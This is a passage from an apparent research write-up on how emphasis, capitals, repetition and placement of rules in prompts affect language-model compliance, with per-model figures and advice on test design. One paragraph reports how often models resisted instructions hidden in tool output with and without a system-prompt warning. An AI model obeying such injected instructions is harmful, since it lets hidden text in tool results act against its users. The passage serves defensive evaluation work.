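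At the third level, which also prescribed the wording of the refusal, the average fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass at this level, a model had to obey the rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so the lower score doesn't mean it broke the original rule more often. As with the locked-authority wording, each level added information as well as firmness, so the gain at the second level can't be credited to tone.

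The benefit of a warning about tool output also varied widely between models. Without one, Grok 4.20 resisted 31.0% of the instructions hidden in tool output and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted 31.6%. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised Grok's figure to 88.9% but Nova's to only 35.2%.

### Keeping position out of a test of emphasis

Position can have a larger effect than emphasis. In *Control Illusion*, one emphatic sentence raised compliance in short prompts by about 10 points on average. In WhoWins, putting two rules in separate messages instead of one, with the same wording, lowered the first rule's share by 20 to 61 points. The models and tasks differ, but when a test changes position along with emphasis, as Inferal's did, readers could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of capitals.

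To separate the effect of repeating a rule from that of moving it, a tester needs three versions of the prompt, with the rule at the start, at the end, and in both places. Suppose a model follows the rule 40% of the time in the first version, 65% in the second and 66% in the third. Without the second version, the tester might conclude that repetition adds 26 points, when 25 of them come from having the rule at the end. The copy at the end should also stay in the same kind of message as the original, because moving it from the system prompt to a user message changes its role as well as its position.

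Capitals are simpler to test because the rule can stay where it is. A tester should still compare the plain and capitalized versions both at the start of a message and further down. If a model already follows the plain rule 90% of the time at the start, capitals can't improve compliance much there, but they might still make a difference further down.
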